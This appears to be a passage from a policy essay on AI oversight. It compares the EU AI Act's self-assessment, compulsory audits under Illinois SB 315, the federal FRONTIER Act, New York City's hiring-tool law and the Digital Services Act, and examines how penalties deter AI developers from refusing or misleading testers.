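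Independence matters because the public sees little of the evidence. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission was examining whether Google manipulated search results to favour its own services. According to Söderlund, the agency closed its investigation soon after a recommendation to sue and published only a short statement. Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the recommendation, but outsiders couldn't check. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. If a national authority finds nothing wrong with the ranking tool, the public will likewise have to take that finding on trust. Some governments may also prefer a lenient authority because it attracts AI companies.

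### Is self-assessment good enough?

The Commission defended self-assessment as a way to limit the burden on companies and on notified bodies, which needed time to build capacity. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but systems such as hiring tools pose different risks. An inexperienced assessor could charge a start-up a large fee, delay its product by months and still miss bias in a hiring tool. Employers who would otherwise have run their own tests might then rely on the assessor's certificate instead.

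An outside assessor who examines a system before sale tests one version on particular data, so the certificate may be of little use after an update, or to an employer whose applicants differ from those in the test. Self-assessment is also normal for many everyday products, whose makers declare that the products meet the standards and face checks later.

The comparison with everyday products is the weakest part of the defence. If a kettle catches fire, its owner notices and complains, and the authority can recall the model. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether the tool treats older people worse. The legal scholar Sylvia Lu, whose work Söderlund draws on, observes that most harms from AI are immaterial and hard to trace. A hiring tool could therefore discriminate for years without producing the kind of accident reports that product regulators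 can rely heavily on.

Authorities can investigate on their own initiative, but critics object that in practice nobody outside the firm will look until somebody reports harm. That is a reasonable prediction when an authority has a small staff and thousands of systems to supervise. Some firms may count on it. Hacker and colleagues recorded "calculated non-compliance" among the consequences raised in their interviews, although they can't say how many companies would try it.

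Legal scholars have suggested requiring independent checks before sale for at least some high-risk systems, or licensing them as governments license medicines. Given the shortage of assessors, a better first step would be for market surveillance authorities to buy a few hiring tools each year and test them undercover. Each firm would then have some reason to fear that an outside test would contradict its own. The authorities could do this on a modest budget and without waiting for notified bodies.

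If those tests found serious problems, the Commission could amend Article 43 through a delegated act to require notified bodies to assess hiring tools. The act would take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. The Commission would have to consider whether enough qualified bodies existed. New York City already requires independent audits of automated hiring tools and has left the work to private firms.

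## Compulsory audits by private firms

New York City's audit rule for hiring tools has been in force since July 2023. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them of the largest AI developers from 2028. In all three cases, the regulated company or its supplier normally chooses and pays the private auditor. This gives governments expertise they lack at little cost to taxpayers, but an auditor that finds many problems may not be hired again the next year.

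An auditor deserves the public's trust if it passes four tests:

- *Competence:* it can find a problem if there is one.
- *Independence:* it loses nothing by reporting the problem.
- *Sufficient access:* it can see the evidence that the question requires.
- *A duty to report to someone other than the client:* the client can't bury the result.

An auditor needs to pass all four tests. Even a skilled and honest auditor with full access does not help the public if only the client's lawyers read the report. The tests can also conflict. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger body of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. A law that compels access could in principle provide both independence and extensive access.

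### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers' safety disclosures, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. The audit rule applies to the same large frontier developers as California's law, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

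From 1 January 2028, such a developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would surely count, but a consulting contract might not, and neither might the free model access that several nonprofit evaluators accept. Nothing prevents a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report or keeping a friendly one indefinitely.

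The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's disclosure rules, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that a named executive will approve the release. The auditor can establish whether the test took place and who approved the release. If the test was far too easy, the developer may still have complied, because the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good.

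Even so, this audit would provide a check on developers' redactions, which readers have to trust under the Californian law that Illinois largely copied. An Illinois auditor must receive the unredacted version of each published document and can compare the two.

The auditor has a right of access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That wording clearly covers documents, but it may not cover interviews with staff or the use of an unreleased model. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. A ban on notes would seriously hinder an auditor comparing hundreds of test records with a published summary.

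The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that the state might obtain one, although they gave it no express right to do so.

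The Illinois Act is therefore strongest on auditor competence and weakest on the duty to report to anyone other than the developer. An auditor who discovered something alarming would have no duty under the Act to tell the state, and the developer's confidentiality terms might forbid it.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

A more ambitious bill is pending in Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that it went to committee on 23 July.

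The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but with express access to staff and systems. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department.

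| | Illinois audit | Licensed verifier in the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the firm | The developer | The developer, from among licensed firms |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the disclosure rules and its own framework? | Are the developer's safety measures adequate? |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Limits on access | Security protocols that the developer sets | Only reasonable, narrowly tailored protocols, and the report must describe any material limit |
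| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously |
| Government's right to the full text | None stated | Yes, on request |

The verifier sends its report to the developer and officials at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to say whether it considers the fixes adequate. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding is wrong, the verifier must report that within a week. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

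The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier loses its licence if the models it has approved turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. But this incentive works only if somebody discovers the failure, and a lenient verifier could go for years without a catastrophe exposing it.

A licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a practical case for some protection, since few small firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar accident, but this immunity is so broad that a merely careless verifier would owe the victims nothing.

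The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomes the bill because it would create a market that attracts former AI engineers and insurance experts. The foundation traces the idea to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, under which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Competition could produce better methods, but it could also make audits easier to pass, because the customers are the companies under audit. The sponsors seem aware of this risk, since the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

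### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the practical steps, which include compulsory independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic.

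David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a generally cool reception outside Anthropic. The politics may shift when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but may meet resistance from the White House.

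One version of the charge, that large companies favour expensive rules because small rivals can't afford them, is a weak objection to audits, at least under the thresholds now proposed. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue can pay an auditor. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the federal bill, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

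Capture could more plausibly happen through the choice of auditor, and Anthropic has proposed giving up some of its power over that choice. The Decoder reports that the company's legislative framework includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient one. A company that wanted lenient auditors would be unlikely to propose this. However, Anthropic already has METR's staff working inside it, so compulsory embedded evaluators would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that has never let any in.

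### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether a paid auditor can be independent comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

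1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so the plant no longer controlled the money.
3. They sent a separate team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a *back-check*.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall.

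Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so a regulator that had responded to the false reports by demanding better-qualified auditors would have misunderstood the problem.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got random assignment of auditors, pooled pay and back-checks together. It also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters, which gave the plants a reason to care what an honest report contained.

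AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that matter here. Gujarat had many auditors to draw from, while very few organisations can examine a leading AI model. A second team can also put a probe in the same chimney, but it is harder to repeat a judgement such as "the company substantially complied with its framework". Back-checks would work best on the parts of an audit that consist of measurements. If a second team repeats a randomly chosen fifth of an auditor's tests, an auditor who has falsified five of them faces this risk:

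chance that the team repeats at least one falsified test = 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

### Hiring-tool audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker.

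The audit centres on one calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so a tool that rejected nearly everyone over fifty could still have good ratios in its published audit.

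For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so and doesn't have to announce its conclusion, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one ignoring the law. An employer whose audit came out badly may also prefer the risk of a fine to publishing evidence that applicants could use against it.

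The city's enforcement made this choice easier. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and it received only two in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them didn't reach the right department.

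The main failure in New York was that most employers never showed they had hired an auditor and almost nobody checked, rather than that auditors were too lenient. Illinois is less likely to have this problem because it has only a handful of companies to watch and must publish a list of those that have registered.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the same very large platforms and search engines that must share data with researchers to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to their data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it begins, and must commit not to sell it any in the 12 months after it ends. A platform can't use the same auditor for more than ten consecutive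 years.

The European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report, but the platform may remove confidential information from the public version. The Commission can also question the auditor directly. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. This system is much stronger than the one in Illinois on access and on the duty to report outside the company.

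The first reports came out in late November 2024, most of them by large accounting and consulting firms. Negative overall opinions were common, partly because a single failed duty is enough to produce one, so the overall opinion didn't distinguish a platform with a minor fault from one with a serious problem. The detailed findings were more useful, but some auditors assessed the Act's vague duties, such as acting in a "timely" manner, using definitions that the platform had supplied. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones that mattered most to the public.

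Even an auditor with no financial tie to a company beyond its fee can thus end up measuring the company against the company's own standard. An accountant has little authority to decide what a new law means before a court has interpreted it, so this isn't necessarily timidity. Auditors in Illinois will have the same difficulty with a framework that the developer wrote.

### Four levels of assurance

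Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels are meant to distinguish an audit based on a slide deck from one based on months of examining logs, even when both find "no material problems."

| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
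| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The bottom row shows that when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no audit could have ruled out that a determined developer was deceiving the auditor about something important. The research on swapped answers and stand-in models suggests the same.

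The levels would help readers only if auditors applied them honestly, and a client will want the highest one it can get. They also measure confidence in an audit's findings rather than safety, so a thorough audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards were poor.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. An opinion on a model's safeguards, for example, would expire when the developer replaced the model. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of things that change daily. By comparison, a yearly audit like Illinois's could describe several models that the developer had already retired.

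Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, the institute that Brundage leads. These organisations would gain from a law that made audits compulsory, and AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill. The paper's case for compulsory audits therefore deserves close examination, though this interest hardly explains why the paper concedes that the two highest levels are out of reach.

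### How to loosen the client's hold

The Gujarat results support having companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors. MINT Research reports that Brundage has raised this option, along with pooled industry funding, and thinks any explicit policy would be better than coming to depend on clients' money by default. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

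Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. If only four firms could audit a leading developer, and two of them already had contracts with it, only two would be left to draw from. An official who chose the auditor could match a biosecurity specialist to a biological risk, but developers could lobby that official. For the first few years, a sensible compromise might be for the regulator to choose from a short list that excludes firms with recent contracts with the developer.

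Pooled funds are easier to arrange. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its law, so the state could have collected audit fees the same way. But a fixed fee also removes the financial incentive to be thorough, so an auditor may do a quick job instead, which is why Gujarat's back-checks mattered.

Rotating audit firms helps less than it seems to. It ends cosy relationships, and a new auditor may notice what the last one had stopped seeing. But if the company still chooses the replacement, every auditor in the market has a reason to look agreeable. Frequent rotation would also waste scarce expertise, as even METR's experienced team needed three visits to OpenAI before it had most of the relevant transcripts. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would address a problem that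 rotating firms does not.

Licensing lets a government exclude incompetent or compromised auditors, but the main penalty, revoking a licence, may be too drastic to use. If the law required every large developer to hire one of only two licensed firms, revoking either firm's licence would give the other a monopoly. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, would be more credible threats.

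Liability would make auditors pay for careless work. Unlimited liability would probably drive them out of the market, while the near-total immunity in the federal bill removes the financial incentive to be careful. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice. Auditors could then still be sued for careless work, and lawmakers could cap the damages at some multiple of the audit fee.

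Auditors also need oversight. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The board inspects audits and can punish audit firms. In 2023, it found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, although it picks many of these because they look risky. Financial auditing has a century of practice behind it, yet it still has failings that would go unnoticed without inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval and which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

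These measures work better together. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool remove their reason to please the client, and back-checks or inspections give them a reason to be accurate. The federal bill includes licensing and some government checks on the verifiers' work, but it lets the developer choose its verifier. Illinois has none of these remedies.

### Who writes the standard, and whether an audit can reassure too much

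Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but standards for auditing the safety of frontier models are only beginning to take shape. If governments don't write them, developers probably will, perhaps through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Developers know the technology best and could move faster than a legislature, but they would also be deciding what counts as passing. American accountants largely policed themselves through peer review until the Enron scandal, and that history is the main argument for requiring a public authority to approve any standards the industry drafts.

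Some critics think compulsory audits are premature regardless of who writes the standards. If the UK's AI Security Institute can't yet certify a system as safe, a private firm with less access is unlikely to do better. Yet a developer could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit, and customers would take this to mean the product was safe. They might then take fewer precautions than if there had been no audit.

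This objection applies more strongly to some audits than others. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI safety to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it published the bad results along with the good, and who approved the release. The Illinois audit consists largely of such questions about records and conduct. The federal bill requires verifiers to make a much harder judgment about whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a new model will contribute to a disaster.

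The stronger bill is therefore also more likely to produce false comfort. Verifiers could reduce this danger by reporting what they could and couldn't test, and by withholding an overall verdict when the evidence doesn't support one. The bill already requires them to describe the limits of each assessment, but it also makes their licence depend on models being acceptably safe, which assumes that verifiers can tell whether a model is safe enough.

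## Penalties for refusing or misleading a tester

Revoking a licence would punish a careless verifier, but not a developer that refused the verifier access or showed it the wrong model. A developer under examination can commit three wrongs: it can breach a *substantive duty*, such as the EU duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk; refuse access to someone entitled to test; or supply false or incomplete information, for instance by connecting the tester to a better-behaved version of the model. Some laws set a lower maximum penalty for one of these wrongs than for another, so a developer with something to hide can work out which carries the lowest maximum penalty.

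### The maximum penalties

Percentages in the table are of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Where the AI Act gives both a percentage and a fixed sum, the maximum fine is the higher of the two, except for smaller companies under Articles 99 and 75c.

| Law | Breaking a substantive duty | Refusing access | False or incomplete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 101) | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
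| AI Act, high-risk systems under national authorities (Article 99) | 3% or €15 million | No separate limit | 1% or €7.5 million |
| AI Act, systems under the AI Office (Article 75c) | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No right of access to refuse | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No right of access to refuse | $1 million, then $3 million |
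| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not listed separately | $1 million, then $3 million |

The European Commission's *Article 101* makes an appeal risky for a model provider, because it lets the Court of Justice increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets the limits on fines for the CV-ranking tool. It doesn't mention refusing access, but a refusal could break the provider's duty to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The fine for that is limited to 3% of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized firms. If the software firm has a turnover of €10 million, it risks at most €300,000 for breaking its main duties and €100,000 for lying to the authority, which could be less than one contract with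 a supermarket chain is worth.

Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the Digital Services Act's limits on fines by national regulators, and the same limits apply when the Commission fines the largest platforms. Denying researchers data counts as breaking a substantive duty, so the fine can reach 6%, while the fine for turning away the Commission's own inspectors can reach 1%.

In Illinois, a developer that withholds documents from its auditor might be liable for failing to have the required audit performed, because the audit rule includes the auditor's right of access. Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue over these penalties. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". New York's legislature originally passed limits of $10 million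 and $30 million, which amendments cut to $1 million and $3 million.

### Can the EU charge a developer for every day it refuses?

A refusal is obvious immediately, but a developer may still prefer a single fine to letting a tester find something worse. A *periodic penalty payment* removes that option by charging the developer for each day it continues to refuse.

According to Prighter, the Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge a very large platform daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, including to make it supply correct and complete information. A platform with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so it could owe up to about €2.7 million a day. After 73 days at that rate, the payments would equal the 1% fine for refusing an inspection, and they would keep growing. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2022) requires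 a formal demand for information to mention these payments or impose them from the start.

The AI Act is much less clear about general-purpose models. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but no article gives the Commission the power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The phrase was already in the original statute that AGORA archived. The 2026 implementing regulation mentions the payments several times in its rules on time limits, but an implementing regulation can't create a penalty that the Act doesn't provide. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a copy of the relevant part of the preamble, refers to fines.

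In July 2026, lawmakers fixed this only for AI systems. *Article 75c* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the AI Office an express power to impose periodic penalty payments on the companies whose systems it supervises, such as a laboratory that sells a chatbot built on its own model. The limit is again 5% of average daily turnover. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new powers have applied since 2 August. A provider could argue from this that lawmakers knew how to write such a power and left models out. That seems the better reading, although no court has ruled on it.

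The Commission therefore has three imperfect options if a laboratory refuses to open its model. It can impose one fine of up to 3%, which may be larger for a long refusal because the Commission must consider duration under Article 101. It might issue a new order and fine the laboratory again for ignoring it, although the laboratory would call this double punishment. Or it could investigate the laboratory's chatbot as a system, which would allow it to impose daily penalties. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Office can use what it collects for any purpose under the Act, so evidence from this investigation could help a case about the model. But the investigation would have to concern the rules for systems, and could not simply replace an evaluation of the model.

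The national authorities that will supervise the ranking tool depend on their own country's law. Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024* (Irish Statute Book, 2024) is a suitable example. It lets the country's online regulator order a company to end a breach, warn it of a deadline, and then charge it for each day it is late. Illinois has a daily penalty of $1,000, but only for failing to file or correct a registration form that identifies the company and its owners. A year of these penalties would total $365,000, which a large developer could afford.

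### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay:

expected penalty = size of the fine × chance of having to pay it

Under the AI Act, a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of paying the full amount, the expected penalty is €60 million. That is enough to deter it from hiding a bad test result to avoid a €40 million delay, but not a €200 million one.

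Under a $1 million limit, the same 10% chance of being caught makes the expected penalty $100,000. Prosecutors might count each false statement as a separate violation, but twenty violations would raise the expected penalty to only $2 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, it would owe about as much for one violation as it earns in half an hour. The American laws must therefore rely mainly on pressures other than fines, such as damage to a developer's reputation.

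The 10% is itself the product of several chances. Somebody has to test the model, the test has to reveal the problem, and the authority has to prove its case and decide to impose a fine. With invented figures:

50% × 40% × 50% = 10%

Suppose the developer restricts access so that a test has only an 8% chance of revealing the problem instead of 40%. The overall chance falls to 2%, and the expected penalty falls from €60 million to €12 million. To make up for that, lawmakers would have to raise the limit on fines from 3% of turnover to 15%. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor who saw only labels could not detect swapped answers, so if that were the only check, no fine would be large enough to deter swapping.

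When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars in the first official notice. The company still cheated for years, using software that the official laboratory test could not detect. Research on ordinary crime also suggests that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does, though companies may calculate the risks more carefully than individual offenders.

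These calculations use the maximum fine, which authorities rarely impose. The chance of any fine may also be low at first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first choice, and says the office may use formal powers when these aren't enough. This approach is reasonable for an honest company that misunderstood a new rule, but a dishonest one may conclude that it can wait for a warning before correcting anything.

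### When lying costs less than telling the truth

Imagine that a national authority asks the software firm for its results for applicants over fifty, and an honest answer would prove a breach. If the firm answers honestly, it faces up to 3% of its turnover. If it lies and the authority finds out, it faces up to 3% for the breach and 1% for the lie, assuming the authority can add the two. Lying costs more on average only if:

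chance of discovery × 4% > 3%

The chance of discovery must therefore exceed 75% before a guilty company has a financial reason to admit a breach. For a general-purpose model, where lying carries a separate fine of up to 3%, it must exceed 50%. Under the Digital Services Act, which has the highest fines for a breach, it must exceed about 86%, so the financial reason to admit one is weakest there.

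Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether a company cooperated, reported the breach itself, and acted deliberately, so real fines don't follow such simple arithmetic. If honesty halved the fine for the breach, a 38% chance of discovery would be enough for the software firm to prefer the truth. But the authority decides on the discount afterwards, so a firm can't be sure of it when choosing what to say. A published discount for early admission would give firms a stronger reason to tell the truth.

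### How long a developer remains at risk

The Commission normally has five years to fine a model provider, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. The five years start again whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, such as requesting information, requesting access or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, plus any time the case spends in court.

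If a laboratory sent misleading test results in March 2027, the Commission would ordinarily have until March 2032 to impose a fine. A request for documents in January 2030 would move that deadline to January 2035, and further steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. Once a fine became final, the Commission would have five years to start collecting it. The Digital Services Act also has a five-year limitation period that investigative steps interrupt, according to Prighter.

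Long periods for imposing fines make them more effective because an employee may come forward years later. But evidence about AI models disappears faster than that. OpenAI, for example, deactivated the model in the Hugging Face attack within weeks. Illinois partly addresses this by making developers keep the full audit report for as long as they offer the model, plus five years. The AI Office can order companies to preserve data and documents about the systems it supervises, and this power may be as useful as any fine.

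### Bans, inferences, executives and contracts

Under the conditions already described, the Commission can keep a model off the market, which can cost a developer far more than a fine. If the imaginary developer earned €5 billion of its €20 billion annual revenue in the EU, a withdrawal would cost it nearly €14 million a day, about five times the highest daily penalty. But a withdrawal would also hurt customers who built products on the model, so officials may hesitate to use this power in a dispute about access.

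A remedy that takes fewer resources is an *adverse inference*, which means treating a refusal as evidence that the hidden material is damaging. EU courts can already do this in some civil cases. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's information about the successful candidate, but that a court could count the employer's complete refusal to share information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The rejected 57-year-old could use the same argument against an employer that refused to explain its ranking tool. The EU's new product liability directive goes further. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software, courts must presume a product defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so it wouldn't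 help the 57-year-old.

A refusal by itself is weak evidence that a developer is breaking a rule. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are breaking one. Half of those 20 refuse access, and so do 8 of the 80 that follow the rule, because they fear leaks. Of the 18 that refuse, 10 (56%) are breaking the rule. That justifies an investigation but not a large fine. Companies also have a right not to be forced to admit an infringement, so the Commission would struggle to base a fine on a refusal alone. A safer rule would bar a developer that refuses a test from relying on its own untested results in its defence.

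The Commission's implementing regulation also allows it to reopen a settled case if it closed the case because of false or incomplete information from a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office can also recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules on AI systems, and it must publish its decisions with the company's name and the penalty. Article 101 does not require publication of fines on model providers.

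Executives may worry more about their own liability than about the company's money. The AI Act sets no personal penalties for them, and the three state laws penalize the developer. The UK's Online Safety Act lets prosecutors charge a named senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to stop the company from ignoring or misleading the regulator. American law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material, and one Volkswagen manager received a seven-year prison sentence for his part in the emissions fraud. Requiring a named executive to certify that testers received the product that customers use would make such cases easier to prove, but companies might assign the job to someone junior unless the law specified the rank.

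Governments can also refuse to buy from a company that obstructs testers. EU procurement rules already allow public bodies to exclude bidders for grave professional misconduct. A buyer could go further, without new legislation, by including a right to test in the contract. Losing government contracts has little effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers, and a ministry that depends on one supplier's model may be unwilling to give it up.

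### What fines under the Digital Services Act have changed

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers. X challenged the decision in court. The fine did not give researchers any data, and there is little evidence so far that it made access easier. The accompanying order to submit a plan was potentially more useful, because X could face daily penalties if it failed to comply.

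Threats of penalties have produced quicker results. In April 2024 TikTok missed a deadline to send the Commission a risk assessment of TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission threatened a fine of up to 1%, daily penalties of up to 5%, and a suspension of the rewards programme. Two days later TikTok suspended the programme itself, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep the programme out of the EU. Because the Commission made all three threats at once, it is unclear which one worked. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok to improve its public library of adverts and did not fine TikTok.

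### Do heavy penalties discourage candour or drive models away?

A developer that expects a large fine for every weakness it reports may write less down or stop looking for weaknesses. Aviation provides good evidence for this concern. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law didn't protect people who caused accidents through gross negligence. A company has lawyers and shareholders, so it differs from a frightened employee, but its internal reports come from employees who may have similar fears.

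This is a good argument for treating an honestly reported fault leniently, but it doesn't justify light penalties for lying or refusing access. Those penalties should be higher than the penalty for the fault being concealed. The EU's rules for high-risk systems do the reverse, capping fines at 1% for false information and 3% for the breach. Lawmakers also need to penalise a failure to test, or a developer could avoid both fines by remaining ignorant of the fault. Article 55 does this for models with systemic risk by requiring the evaluation itself.

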